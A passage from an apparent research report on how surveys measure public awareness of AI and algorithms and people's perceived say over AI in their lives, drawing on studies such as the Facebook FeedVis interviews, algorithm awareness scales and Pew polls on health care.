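Given these records, different survey questions need different interpretations. Some questions ask whether people have *heard* of AI in welfare. News coverage is enough to inform them of that, and MPs and campaigners had publicly criticised DWP's tools before the 2024 survey. Some of the people who said no had presumably seen such coverage and paid no attention. The same may be true of loans and job applications. Low scores on these questions reflect some mixture of little publicity and little interest.

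A respondent can't learn from news coverage whether AI was used in a decision about her. If nobody sent her a notice, the fact that she didn't know isn't evidence that she wasn't paying attention. Pollsters should find out what the organisation told people before describing them as unaware of AI in such decisions.

Failure to read notices is the main obstacle to awareness only when most people receive one. Among people whose applications AI has assessed, the share who know this from a notice is *n* × *r*, where *n* is the share who receive a notice and *r* is the share of those who read and remember it. Suppose that a fifth of the New York employers used covered tools, that each had the same number of applicants, and that website notices were the only ones. Then *n* was about 17%, and 83% of the assessed applicants would not have known from a notice even if everyone who received one had read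 and remembered it.

The objection is stronger against registers, which inform only people who consult them. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, acknowledges that the British public may not seek out information about algorithmic tools. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021), the research behind the UK register, describes how researchers spent more than five hours with each of 36 people over three weeks, discussing algorithms in policing, parking and recruitment. Most had not thought much about the subject before. Publishing another hundred records is therefore unlikely to raise public awareness much by itself, though it may help journalists and campaigners who consult the register.

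Timing and placement probably matter too. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's report on the same research, says participants thought that having the information before or during contact with an algorithm was more important when the stakes were high. This was the preference of a small group who had spent hours on the subject, and people often ignore information they have asked for. Even motivated readers can struggle with a badly placed notice. Students in the 391-employer study were deliberately looking for disclosures, and NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the researchers describing some of the disclosures as "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating".

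An experiment could measure *r* directly. A lender that uses AI on every application could send a notice to a random half of its applicants, and an independent pollster could ask applicants from both halves a week later whether AI had been involved. If 40% of those who got the notice and 15% of the rest said yes, the notice would have raised awareness by 25 percentage points. The 15% would have guessed or already suspected it. Polling other applicants from both halves three months later would show how much of the increase had faded.

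## News feeds: interviews, demonstrations and algorithm awareness scales

Social media companies don't tell users each time software leaves a friend's post out of their feed. But the post is still on the friend's own page, so researchers can show it to the user and watch the response. They can't easily do the same for a refused loan, because only the bank knows how its software assessed the application. Feeds are therefore a good place to study how people react when they discover an influence they hadn't noticed. Researchers use the term "algorithm awareness" for knowing that software selects and orders what one sees online.

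### Forty people see their missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. At the time, Facebook weighed close to 100,000 factors to choose which posts to show each user. Sessions lasted one to three hours and began with questions that did not mention any algorithm. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post, and to say whether it would appear in their feed. They also asked whether participants missed posts they would have liked to see, and why.

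Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They believed the feed showed every post from their friends and the pages they followed. If they missed one, they thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

The researchers then opened FeedVis, a tool they had built for the study. It showed up to a week of posts in two columns, one with everything the participant's friends had posted and the other with only the posts that had appeared in the participant's feed. A second screen sorted friends by how often Facebook had shown their posts, from almost never to almost always.

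Fifteen of the 25 were very surprised by how much longer the full column was. Eleven discovered that they had been wrong about friends whose posts never appeared. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post, and a few had thought that a friend had left Facebook. Others had taken the silence personally, including one woman who had never seen a friend's posts and had concluded that they weren't close.

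These people had noticed an effect of the software and blamed a person for it. If a pollster had asked whether they had noticed an algorithm at work, they would have said no, although some of them had already changed their view of a friendship because of one. A mortgage applicant who blames the branch manager for a decision made by software could give the same answer.

Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, especially those by family and close friends. Nine said that Facebook should not decide what they saw. When Eslami and colleagues let participants rearrange the results, participants moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different category. They moved 17% of a random selection of shown and hidden posts.

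By the end of the study, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter. Their feelings changed within a single visit, as they learned that many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings or comments between other people, which they were glad to have missed. Researchers who told people about the filter and immediately asked for their opinion would probably have recorded only the anger.

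### How the others had found out

Most of the 15 participants who already knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven reasoned that Facebook had too much material for the feed to show it all. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news.

Participants who knew about the filter also visited Facebook more often, an average of 27 times a day compared with 7 for those who didn't know. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about it, because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed settings knew. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of friends' posts that Facebook hid made no noticeable difference, so longer or heavier exposure to the filter apparently taught people little.

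With so few participants, only large differences would have shown up. It is also unclear whether adjusting settings teaches people that Facebook filters posts, or whether people adjust them because they already know. Still, *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (2020) similarly argues that people learn much of what they know about algorithms from using them. On a feed, they can like a post and see what appears next, or compare the feed with a friend's page. Someone whose benefit claim goes through a fraud model can't experiment or compare results in this way, which helps explain why so few people know about such tools.

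The 62.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for Facebook users in general. The sample roughly matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and social class, but it was not random, and 21 of the 40 people worked or studied at the University of Illinois. Even a random sample of 40 would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The figure is also more than ten years old, and feeds have been in the news a great deal since. The findings on how people explained missing posts will probably hold up longer than the 62.5% figure.

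### Two to six months later

Eslami and colleagues later emailed all the participants to ask whether the study had changed their satisfaction with the feed or how they used Facebook. Thirty replied, and 21 of them said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by liking posts more selectively or visiting a friend's page to bring that friend back into the feed. Three used Facebook less. The woman who had thought she and her friend weren't close stopped using it, because she felt Facebook had lied to her.

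The paper reports that 83% changed their behaviour, but it also mentions nine people who reported no change in their use, which would make the share 70%. If none of the ten people who didn't reply had changed anything, the 21 who tried to influence their feeds would be just over half of all participants. The email may also have prompted some of the answers, because it gave "liking" more posts and sorting by date as examples of possible changes, and people reported both. Nobody checked the answers against the participants' accounts.

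Participants who already knew about the filter reported much the same changes as those who had just learned of it, so discovering that it existed can't fully explain the changes. Seeing which friends it hid may have mattered more, or people may have paid more attention to their feeds after spending hours discussing them. The study had no control group, so it can't separate these explanations.

The evidence on control is weaker still. According to the paper's summary, awareness strengthened people's overall feelings of control, but neither emailed question asked about control, so this claim rests on what people volunteered. One participant felt less snubbed when her posts got little response, because she now knew that not everyone saw them. Another felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time. Satisfaction with the feed, which is not a measure of control, was the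 same or higher for 24 people and lower for six.

### National surveys of algorithm awareness

Surveys can show how common awareness is, which a study of 40 people can't. *Kjennskap til algoritmer* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) compares two surveys of Norwegians from late 2016 and late 2018, each with about 1,600 respondents from a web panel. Respondents reported how aware they were that algorithms present recommendations, adverts and other content online, with Spotify, YouTube and social media given as examples. The table shows the percentage who said they had no awareness of this.

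| Group | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58 | 41 |
| Men | 53 | 34 |
| Women | 64 | 48 |
| Aged 15–29 | 37 | 27 |
| Aged 30–49 | 48 | 26 |
| Aged 50 and over | 78 | 60 |
| No higher education | 64 | 46 |
| Short higher education | 50 | 31 |
| Long higher education | 36 | 24 |

A fall of about 18 points in two years is large, though nearly half of it was matched by a rise in the next answer up, "low" awareness. The share claiming high or very high awareness rose only from 9% in 2016 to 12% in 2018. Gran and colleagues say their data don't explain the change. They suggest that people noticed the new EU data protection rules of May 2018 and that spring's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which concerned the data of 50 million Facebook users. More people were also using streaming services and social media.

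Some of the increase may come from people learning the word "algorithm", which the question used. People who already knew that Spotify chose songs for them may have picked up the term from the news. Gran and colleagues acknowledge that using the word risks missing people who know the phenomenon by another name. They also warn that respondents may overstate their awareness. If people do so equally in both years, the trend is unaffected, but the gap between men and women could partly reflect a difference in confidence, as with "not sure" answers on Pew's quiz.

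In Norway, the gap between the least and most educated groups narrowed from 28 points to 22, and people aged 30 to 49 overtook the youngest group, but the gap between men and women grew by about 4 points. In Germany, the education gap widened. reframe[Tech], a German initiative on algorithms and the public interest, reports that the share of highly educated people who knew little or nothing about the term "algorithm" fell from 31% to 17% between 2018 and 2022. Among people with the least schooling, it fell by only 7 points, to 68%. The two results are compatible because the German survey began as the Norwegian one ended and measured familiarity with the term, not with how algorithms are used.

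Gran and colleagues also used cluster analysis, which groups people who gave similar answers, to sort internet users into six types: the unaware, the uncertain, the affirmative, the neutral, the sceptical and the critical. The last four names describe people's opinions, not how much they know. People who know that an algorithm picks their news can welcome it, resent it or not care, so awareness alone is a poor guide to whether they feel they have lost anything.

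In January 2019, Pew found that 74% of American respondents did not know that Facebook kept a list of their advertising preferences, the data behind the adverts in their feeds. *Managing Algorithms*, an article from the international media research association IAMCR, cites this finding and presents lack of awareness as part of the reason people are sceptical about algorithms. That explanation is doubtful for the article's main example, a 2018 Pew report in which 66% of respondents thought it unfair for algorithms to calculate personal finance scores. The pollster had just told respondents about the practice when they answered, so their objections can't come from not knowing about it.

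These surveys date from a period when software mostly chose among things that people had written. It now also writes some of what people read, such as the AI summaries at the top of search results. Gran and colleagues remarked in 2021 that fewer people knew AI could create the news they read than knew it could recommend things, though they didn't measure this. Questions about selection can't fill the gap, because a reader today could know all about personalisation and still not realise that software wrote the paragraph she is reading. Eder and Sehl, in *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?*, surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom about personalised news in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

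Researchers could adapt the FeedVis method to AI summaries by asking readers what they think a summary left out, then showing them the summary beside its source articles with the omitted passages highlighted. Feeds have become harder to study this way because, when most posts come from strangers, there is no complete list of friends' posts to show beside the feed.

### A scale built from statements

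To compare awareness across large groups of people, researchers use scales, which are sets of questions whose answers combine into a score. The Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, or AMCA, which Brahim Zarouali and two colleagues published in 2021, consists of 13 statements in four groups. *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness* (Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş, 2024) reproduces all the statements. The table gives one from each group, simplified.

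| Dimension | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | 4 | Algorithms show other people different content from what I see |
| Automated decision-making | 3 | Algorithms need no human judgement to decide what to show me |
| Human-algorithm interplay | 3 | What algorithms recommend to me depends on my behaviour online |
| Ethical considerations | 3 | Recommendations can reflect human prejudices and stereotypes |

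People rate how aware they are of what each statement describes, from 1 (not at all aware) to 5 (completely aware). The statements have blanks for a platform and a type of content, so the same scale can cover films on one service and news on another. In *Algoritmik Medya İçeriği Farkındalık Ölçeğinin (AMCA-scale) Türkçe Uyarlaması*, Karakoç Keskin and Demirel (2025) tested their Turkish version on Netflix, Instagram and YouTube.

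To validate a Turkish version of such a scale, Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş had two translators put the items into Turkish and two others translate them back for comparison with the original. The phrases "human judgments" and "prejudices and stereotypes" did not translate well, so three experts decided on their wording. The researchers then interviewed seven students and a computer scientist to check that they understood the items as intended, and gave the scale to 414 students at one university.

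Next came confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as the design says they should. Each item gets a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows its dimension, with 1 meaning perfectly. The loadings ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. To test whether the items in a dimension measure the same thing, researchers average the squares of their loadings:

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)/*k*

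Here λ is a loading, *k* is the number of items and AVE is the "average variance extracted". An AVE above 0.5 means the dimension explains more than half of the variation in its items. Researchers also want the square root of the AVE to exceed the dimension's correlation with every other dimension, since otherwise two dimensions may not be distinct. Content filtering meets this standard, with a square root of 0.79 and a highest correlation of 0.67. Automated decision-making is weaker. The paper gives its AVE as 0.50 in one place, but the square root reported elsewhere implies only 0.47.

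The scale as a whole had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, so people answered very consistently. But none of these tests shows that the answers are true. Someone who ticks 4 for every statement is perfectly consistent, whether she knows a great deal or doesn't like to admit ignorance. All 13 statements describe things the researchers take to be true, so the scale, like a checklist without decoys, can't identify people who claim awareness they don't have. It is more useful for comparing groups that probably overstate their awareness by similar amounts than for estimating how many people know that their feed is filtered.

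### A test with right and wrong answers

German researchers built an algorithm literacy test whose questions have correct answers and an "I don't know" option. They started with 46 questions, some of which named things that don't use algorithms, such as printed magazines. After trials with 331 and then 1,041 German internet users in 2019, they kept 11 questions on awareness of where algorithms are used and 11 on knowledge of how they work.

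They chose the questions with a Rasch model, which places people and questions on the same scale. If a person's ability is θ and a question's difficulty is δ, the probability *p* of a correct answer follows from

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − δ

The value of *p* is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. The researchers dropped questions that didn't fit this pattern, duplicated the difficulty of others or were so easy that they didn't distinguish between respondents. For instance, 97% of people in the first trial knew that algorithms don't draw on our dreams. The model also lets researchers replace an outdated question and still compare new scores with earlier ones, which partly solves the problem of answer keys going out of date.

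On average, people in the second trial answered 6.2 of the 11 awareness questions and 5.1 of the 11 knowledge questions correctly. Scores correlated moderately with education (about 0.33) but hardly at all with time spent online (0.09). Like the Illinois findings on years of membership, this suggests that people learn little from exposure alone. People who said they often thought about algorithms scored higher on awareness, but this correlation, 0.41, leaves more than 80% of the variation in scores unexplained, so self-reported interest in algorithms can't replace a test.

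The researchers also checked the test against practical tasks, which provide evidence that AMCA's internal consistency statistics can't. In one, people predicted which video YouTube would play after a song by a popular folk singer. In another, they advised a shopper on how to get rid of the adverts for trekking gear he kept seeing online after buying a backpack. Higher scorers on both halves of the test did better. They did slightly worse on one picture, a remote control, which they were more likely to label as using algorithms. They may well have been thinking of the smart television it controls.

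A test like this is better evidence of awareness than AMCA, but a study of lost influence would also need separate questions on control.

### Acting on what one knows

Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2023), in *Attitudinal and behavioral correlates of algorithmic awareness*, found that among German and American social media users, greater awareness predicted attempts to counteract filtering. The relationship between awareness and attitudes depended on people's motives, such as whether they mainly wanted accurate information or wanted to defend their existing views. But the attempts to counteract filtering could instead lead to greater awareness, because people can discover that a feed is filtered by changing its settings.

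Experiments can settle whether awareness of an algorithm changes how people perceive it, and one suggests caution about inferring this from survey answers alone. In a student experiment with Instagram users, those who already knew more about the algorithm thought it responded to them more, but manipulating awareness had no significant effect on how responsive people found it. The null result could also mean that the information was too brief or too familiar to make a difference. A FeedVis session, which lasts for hours and shows people their own friends, is a much stronger treatment than a paragraph of text.

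The effects on politics are even less clear. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* notes that evidence is limited on whether knowing about curation makes people more or less receptive to political content. A voter may know that software chose a post for her and still believe it, so awareness may not protect people from influence.

People who act on what they know may also act on mistaken theories. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports ten "folk theories" of how Facebook's feed worked, from interviews with 40 users. Eslami and colleagues mention users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were actually prominent because other people liked them. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, surveyed 2,106 people in the Netherlands about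 such misconceptions. A person with a wrong theory can feel more in control of her feed without having any more influence over it.

The opposite reaction is resignation, when people know about the software but do nothing because they see no alternative. One participant in the Illinois study felt like "a mouse" in an experiment but accepted this in exchange for a free service. The participant was nonetheless an active user, who was on Facebook all day and had a theory about how to get pictures into friends' feeds. Months later, this participant reported feeling less empowered because the rules could change at any time.

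Someone can also feel powerless without knowing about the filter. Another participant was astonished to learn that Facebook hid posts. She or he had never used the settings and thought users couldn't control the feed because they just received what Facebook gave them. These two people would score at opposite ends of an awareness test, although both doubted they had much control.

Questions about satisfaction and behaviour can't identify resignation, because resigned and contented users may both say they are satisfied and have changed nothing. The rearrangement task in the Illinois study comes closer to identifying it. The participants, most of whom ended up satisfied, still moved 43% of their friends when given the chance, though some may have done so only because the researchers asked them to.

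A better test would give people a working control. Researchers could first show participants their hidden posts and ask whether they wanted to change the filter and whether they thought they could. They would then give a random half a simple way to choose which friends' posts appear, and record who used it over six months. If people who had said nothing could be done used the control as much as everyone else, they had been resigned. If they didn't use it, they may have been content with the feed or may have doubted that the control would work.

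## Questions about say, control and power

Resigned feed users are hard to identify from their behaviour, but pollsters can measure perceived say by asking people how much influence they think they have over whether or how AI is used on them. Few surveys ask the same people about both awareness and perceived say, but Pew did so for health care in June 2026.

### Patients and their doctors' AI

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports answers from 3,488 US adults on Pew's probability panel. Pew asked them whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care; 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. The table gives the answers to three other questions.

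| Question | Answers (% of adults) |
|---|---|
| How much say they have over whether a provider uses AI in their care | A great deal or quite a bit 17, some 16, not too much or none 53, not sure 14 |
| Whether they want more say | Want more 63, comfortable with what they have 21, not sure 16 |
| How important it is that a provider tells them about AI | Extremely or very 72, somewhat 16, not too or not at all 7, not sure 6 |

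"Not sure" is the most accurate answer for a patient whose doctor has never mentioned AI, because software can read a scan or draft a doctor's notes without the patient noticing. The 37% who said no are harder to believe. Yam and colleagues note that AI is increasingly common in hospitals and doctors' offices, and most patients have no more reason to answer "no" than "yes". Still, nobody compared the answers with medical records, and some of the 37% may rarely see a doctor.

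People with more education were more likely to say that a provider had used AI, but no less likely to be unsure. In the Pew Research Center appendix, 25% of people with a postgraduate degree said yes and 48% were not sure. Among those with a high school education or less, 11% said yes and 46% were not sure. Of the 607 respondents who said yes, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how their provider had used AI.

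Pew Research Center (2026) also asked half the sample which uses of AI a provider should tell patients about. Of these respondents, 81% wanted to know about AI that makes a diagnosis or analyses scans, 72% about AI that takes notes during an appointment and 56% about AI that schedules one. Doctors may have a reason not to tell patients, though. In June 2025, Pew asked people to imagine that a doctor had given them a promising treatment and that they later found out AI had recommended it. In response, 45% said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them, and 13% said they would feel better.

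Most people who reported little or no say did not know of any AI in their care. Only 16% of adults said a provider had used it, so at least 37% of adults reported little or no say but did not report that a provider had used AI. That is about seven in ten of those who reported little or no say. They were probably describing what they expect to happen, or how much say they have at the doctor's in general, since they can't have been describing a loss of influence they had knowingly experienced as patients.

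Patients have never had much say over which scanner examines them or which laboratory tests their blood. Without a comparison question about one of these, it is hard to know whether 53% is high. If 50% of patients also said they had little or no say over which laboratory their doctor uses, AI would account for very little of their feeling that they lack a say.

The order of the questions may also have lowered how much say respondents felt they had. In the published results, the questions about being told about AI use come before the one about say. If respondents answered in that order, they had just been thinking about doctors who use AI without mentioning it. Only half of the respondents saw the list of tasks, so Pew could check whether that half reported having less say than the other half.

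### Why White adults report less say

In the health care survey, 60% of White adults said they had little or no say, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. "Not sure" answers don't explain the gap, since it is just as wide among people who gave a definite answer. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because a similar gap appeared a year earlier. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report that 63% of White adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 47% of Hispanic, 45% of Black and 40% of Asian adults.

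These answers probably don't measure actual influence, because that would mean White Americans have the least influence over AI of the four groups. The public doesn't seem to believe that. In August 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) asked how well the people who design AI take account of different groups' experiences and views. For White adults, 41% said very or somewhat well, compared with 25% for Asian, 19% for Black and 17% for Hispanic adults, though about four in ten were unsure about each group. Influence over design is not the same as a say in one's own care, but it would be odd if the group with the most influence over design had the least say in its care.

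Age explains part of the gap between White and Hispanic adults. In the 2025 survey, 74% of people aged 65 and over reported little or no control, compared with 42% of those under 30, and White adults are older on average. A rough calculation from the age make-up of the two groups suggests that age alone would put White adults about 5 points higher, but the actual difference was 16 points.

Differences in what people expect may explain more. In one survey question, 86% of White adults thought a provider should tell them about AI used in a diagnosis, compared with 64% of Black adults. In 2025, 66% of White adults wanted more control over AI in their lives, compared with 51% to 53% of the other groups. Even if two patients at the same clinic have the same rights, one who expects her doctor to consult her about AI will notice that he hasn't, while one who never expected it may answer "some" because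 her doctor generally listens to her. Pew's published tables aren't enough to confirm this, and the groups could also differ in how much they trust doctors or how they tend to answer surveys.

If expectations shape the answers, perceived say is a seriously flawed measure of how people's influence changes over time. People who get used to having no say may stop expecting any. They would then report more satisfaction, and perhaps more say, while their actual influence stayed the same or shrank.

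### Control over AI in one's own life

Pew asks more generally how much control people think they have in whether AI is used in their lives. It also asks whether they are comfortable with the control they have or would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew put both questions to the public in August 2024 and June 2025, and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The table shows percentages.

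| Answer | Public, 2024 | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit of control | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| Some control | 27 | 30 | 31 |
| Not too much or none | 59 | 57 | 46 |
| Would like more control | 55 | 61 | 57 |
| Comfortable with current control | 19 | 17 | 38 |
| Not sure whether they want more | 26 | 21 | 4 |

Perceived control barely changed in those ten months. The fall from 59% to 57% could be chance, because the margin of error for a difference between the two public surveys is about 2.3 points. The 6-point rise in people wanting more control is too large to be chance, but the share who were not sure fell by 5 points, so much of the rise may have come from people who were previously unsure. Two surveys are also too few to establish a trend.

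The experts are a useful comparison because they presumably know better than most people where AI is used. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 79% of them thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of the public said they did. Yet the share reporting little or no control was 13 points lower among experts than among the public, mostly because fewer experts answered "none" (8%, compared with 18% of the public).

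The experts may have felt more in control for reasons other than their knowledge of AI. 76% of them expected its increased use to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public, and many earn their living from it. Their answers were also unweighted. Among the public, people with more education felt less in control. In 2025, 62% of those with a postgraduate degree reported little or no control, compared with 54% of those with a high school education or less. Just under half of the experts reported little or no control, both at companies and at universities.

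The question also combines different situations. Someone can choose not to use ChatGPT, but she can't stop her bank from using AI to score her loan application. If she answers "some", she may mean full control over the first and none over the second. The health care question is better in this respect because it names who is using the AI. It also has a "not sure" option, which the general question lacks, so the 53% and the 57% aren't directly comparable. Among people who gave a definite answer about health care, 62% reported little or no say.

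Few people bring up control on their own. In June 2025, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high, and Pew asked half of this group for their main reason. Of those asked, 8% said that nobody controls AI and 9% said that AI will take over, which together represent about one in ten adults overall. More people mentioned human abilities and relationships getting worse. Others may have had control in mind without giving it as their main reason, but a much larger share of adults, 57%, reported little or no control when Pew asked them directly.

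### Who gains power from AI

Other pollsters ask who gains power instead of how much say the respondent has. In a 2026 Johns Hopkins University poll on who will gain power from AI, about four in ten people named large technology companies, nearly one in five named AI systems and fewer than one in ten named individuals. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 59% of 1,000 registered voters thought AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it.

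People who name technology companies expect some humans to gain power over others. That could be part of gradual disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use growing wealth to shape policy, but it would also describe an ordinary monopoly. Far fewer people chose the answer closest to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that AI systems themselves will gain power. Some of them may have been thinking of a sudden takeover, which is not what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

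These questions are about society as a whole, so people can answer them from what they have seen in the news. Someone can believe that technology companies are gaining power without noticing any change in how her own bank or employer treats her. Direct accounts are rarer, but *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster's commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers like them to employers. Focus groups can show what people mean when they talk about power, but not how many people feel that way.

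Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in 2019, 58% of voters were more concerned about the government and 35% about technology companies. By 2026 the balance had shifted 28 points toward technology companies, which implies that they led by about 5 points. A pollster who worked on the survey linked the change to AI. That is plausible, but a pandemic, two changes of president and many disputes over social media happened in the same seven years, and any of these could have changed how voters see the government or technology companies.

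### What political efficacy can add

Political scientists have asked people about their influence for much longer. Political efficacy is the belief that one can affect what the government does. Campbell, Gurin and Miller introduced the idea in *The Voter Decides* (1954), and the American National Election Studies (ANES), which surveys Americans around national elections, has asked about it since 1952. Two of its best-known items ask whether people agree with these statements:

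- "People like me don't have any say about what the government does"
- "Public officials don't care much what people like me think"

Both items measure external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people. Another item, on whether politics seems too complicated to understand, measures internal efficacy, which is confidence in one's own ability to take part. The distinction would be useful in surveys about AI, because a patient who thinks she couldn't understand a diagnostic tool has a different problem from one who thinks her doctor would ignore her objection. Pew's questions on say and control don't separate the two kinds of efficacy.

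To measure external efficacy, ANES scores each respondent on two statements, giving 100 for disagreeing, 0 for agreeing and 50 for neither, then averages the two scores. A higher score means the respondent thinks government is more responsive, whether or not it is.

The long ANES series makes it easier to judge whether a change is unusual. In 1960 about a quarter of Americans agreed that officials don't care much what people like them think, and by 1994 about two-thirds did. AI can't have caused that fall in efficacy. The Vietnam War, Watergate and a general loss of trust in institutions are more likely causes. ANES has changed the answer options over the years, which makes it harder to compare decades.

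A 10-point fall in external efficacy between 2024 and 2028 would be well within the range of past changes, and an election could account for some of it. Clarke and Acock's *National Elections and Political Attitudes* (1989) found that people who had voted for winning candidates felt more efficacious afterwards. A scandal, a recession or a change in the survey's format could account for more of the fall. Even a fall that coincided exactly with the spread of AI in government would be weak evidence that AI caused it, because AI is spreading nearly everywhere at once.

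To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need places that adopted it at different times. If external efficacy fell by 6 points in counties whose benefits offices had started using AI and by 5 points in similar counties whose offices hadn't, the best estimate of AI's effect would be the 1-point difference. Most claimants wouldn't know that their office had started using AI, because so few people have heard of AI in welfare. The effect would have to come from how the office treated them, for example if staff became less willing to listen to explanations.

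Efficacy could also stay steady while voters' real influence declined. If elections continued but decided less, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest could happen, voters would still see candidates competing for their support and might reasonably keep believing that officials care what they think.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists have long known that people can feel in control when they aren't. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When she later asked what they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted an average of $8.67 and the others $1.96, although choosing didn't improve the chance of winning.

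Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a study also called *The Illusion of Control*, found a similar effect with social media feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed when it had settings to adjust it, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. Satisfaction isn't the same as perceived control, but the result suggests that companies could make users feel better about AI by adding settings that have no effect.

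The same could happen in a clinic. If a hospital added a box to its admission form saying "I agree to the use of AI in my care" but treated everyone the same whether or not they ticked it, many patients would probably report in Pew's next survey that they had more say. New York's rules on hiring tools are already close to this, because employers must tell applicants how to request a different process but usually don't have to provide one.

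Using AI may also make people overconfident. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use appears to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". Confident people may also take up AI sooner, and the sample was not random. But if she is right, heavy users could report more control over AI when they haven't gained any.

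People don't always overestimate their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore, in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control* (2011), found that people tend to overestimate it when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. That would make survey answers less sensitive to real changes. Suppose people's actual control is *a*, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they report a value *r* halfway between the truth and the middle of the scale:

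*r* = 50 + 0.5 × (*a* − 50)

If actual control fell from 80 to 20, reported control would fall only from 65 to 35. A pollster would see half the real loss, and a smaller loss might fall within the margin of error. The factor of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated the actual factor for AI.

People can also feel powerless for reasons that have little to do with AI. A patient who has a rushed doctor, poor insurance or a long history of being ignored may report having no say over AI because she has no say over anything else in her care. Others have more control than they realise. Someone might be able to refuse an AI note-taker just by asking, but still answer that she has none because nobody has told her she can.

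A hospital could measure the gap between how much say patients think they have over the use of AI in their care and how much they actually have. It would first ask patients whether they expected it to honor a request to keep AI out of their care. It would then invite a random half of them to make that request, and check their records to see whether it was honored. If 30% of patients expected the hospital to honor the request and it honored 80% of requests, patients would be underestimating their influence, and telling them about the option might be enough to correct this. If 60% expected it to and it honored 10%, they would be overestimating their influence, and a survey of perceived say alone would not reveal this.

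## Whether awareness can stand in for noticing a loss of influence

A patient who overestimates how much say she has can lose some of it without realising. Awareness surveys could help reveal such losses if people who know where AI is used also tend to notice when it reduces their influence. To test this, researchers would need to identify people whose influence over a decision has fallen because of AI and measure what share of them notice. None of the surveys described so far measures this. Researchers would also need the share of people who believe they have lost influence to AI when they haven't, because people who blame AI for everything would otherwise appear to be good at noticing real losses.

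### Five steps to detecting a loss

Imagine a woman with an irregular income who claims benefits every year. She used to explain her income to an officer, who often accepted the explanation. The office then buys an AI tool that scores claims, and officers begin to follow the score, so her explanations change the outcome less often. To detect fully what has happened, she has to take five steps:

- Presence: she knows that the office uses AI.
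- Role: she knows that the tool scores her claim and that officers rely on the score.
- Change: she notices that the office treats her claim differently from before.
- Loss: she realises that her explanation now counts for less.
- Attribution: she connects this to the tool, not to a new officer or stricter rules.

A claimant need not go through these steps in order. She might feel ignored first, ask why, and only then learn about the tool. But she must complete all five to fully detect the loss, so few people would do so even if the success rate at each step were fairly high. Suppose 18% of claimants know that the office uses AI. If half of those know what the tool does, 60% of that half notice a change, 70% of those recognise a loss and 80% of those blame the tool, then about 3% of claimants detect the loss. All of these rates except the 18% are invented.

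The table shows how far each type of survey question gets.

| Type of question | Steps it reaches |
|---|---|
| Recognition tests and checklists | Presence, for products in general |
| "Have you heard of this use of AI?" | Presence, for one named use |
| "Has a doctor used AI in your care?" | Presence in the person's own case, unchecked |
| Algorithm awareness scales and tests | Presence and role |
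| Questions about say and control | Part of loss: how much influence people think they have now |

None of these questions measures whether people notice a change or what they attribute it to. Pollsters who repeat a question learn whether the average answer has changed, but not whether a particular person has noticed anything different. The Facebook interviews by Eslami and colleagues came closest to measuring attribution, because the interviewers asked people why they had missed posts before bringing up any software.

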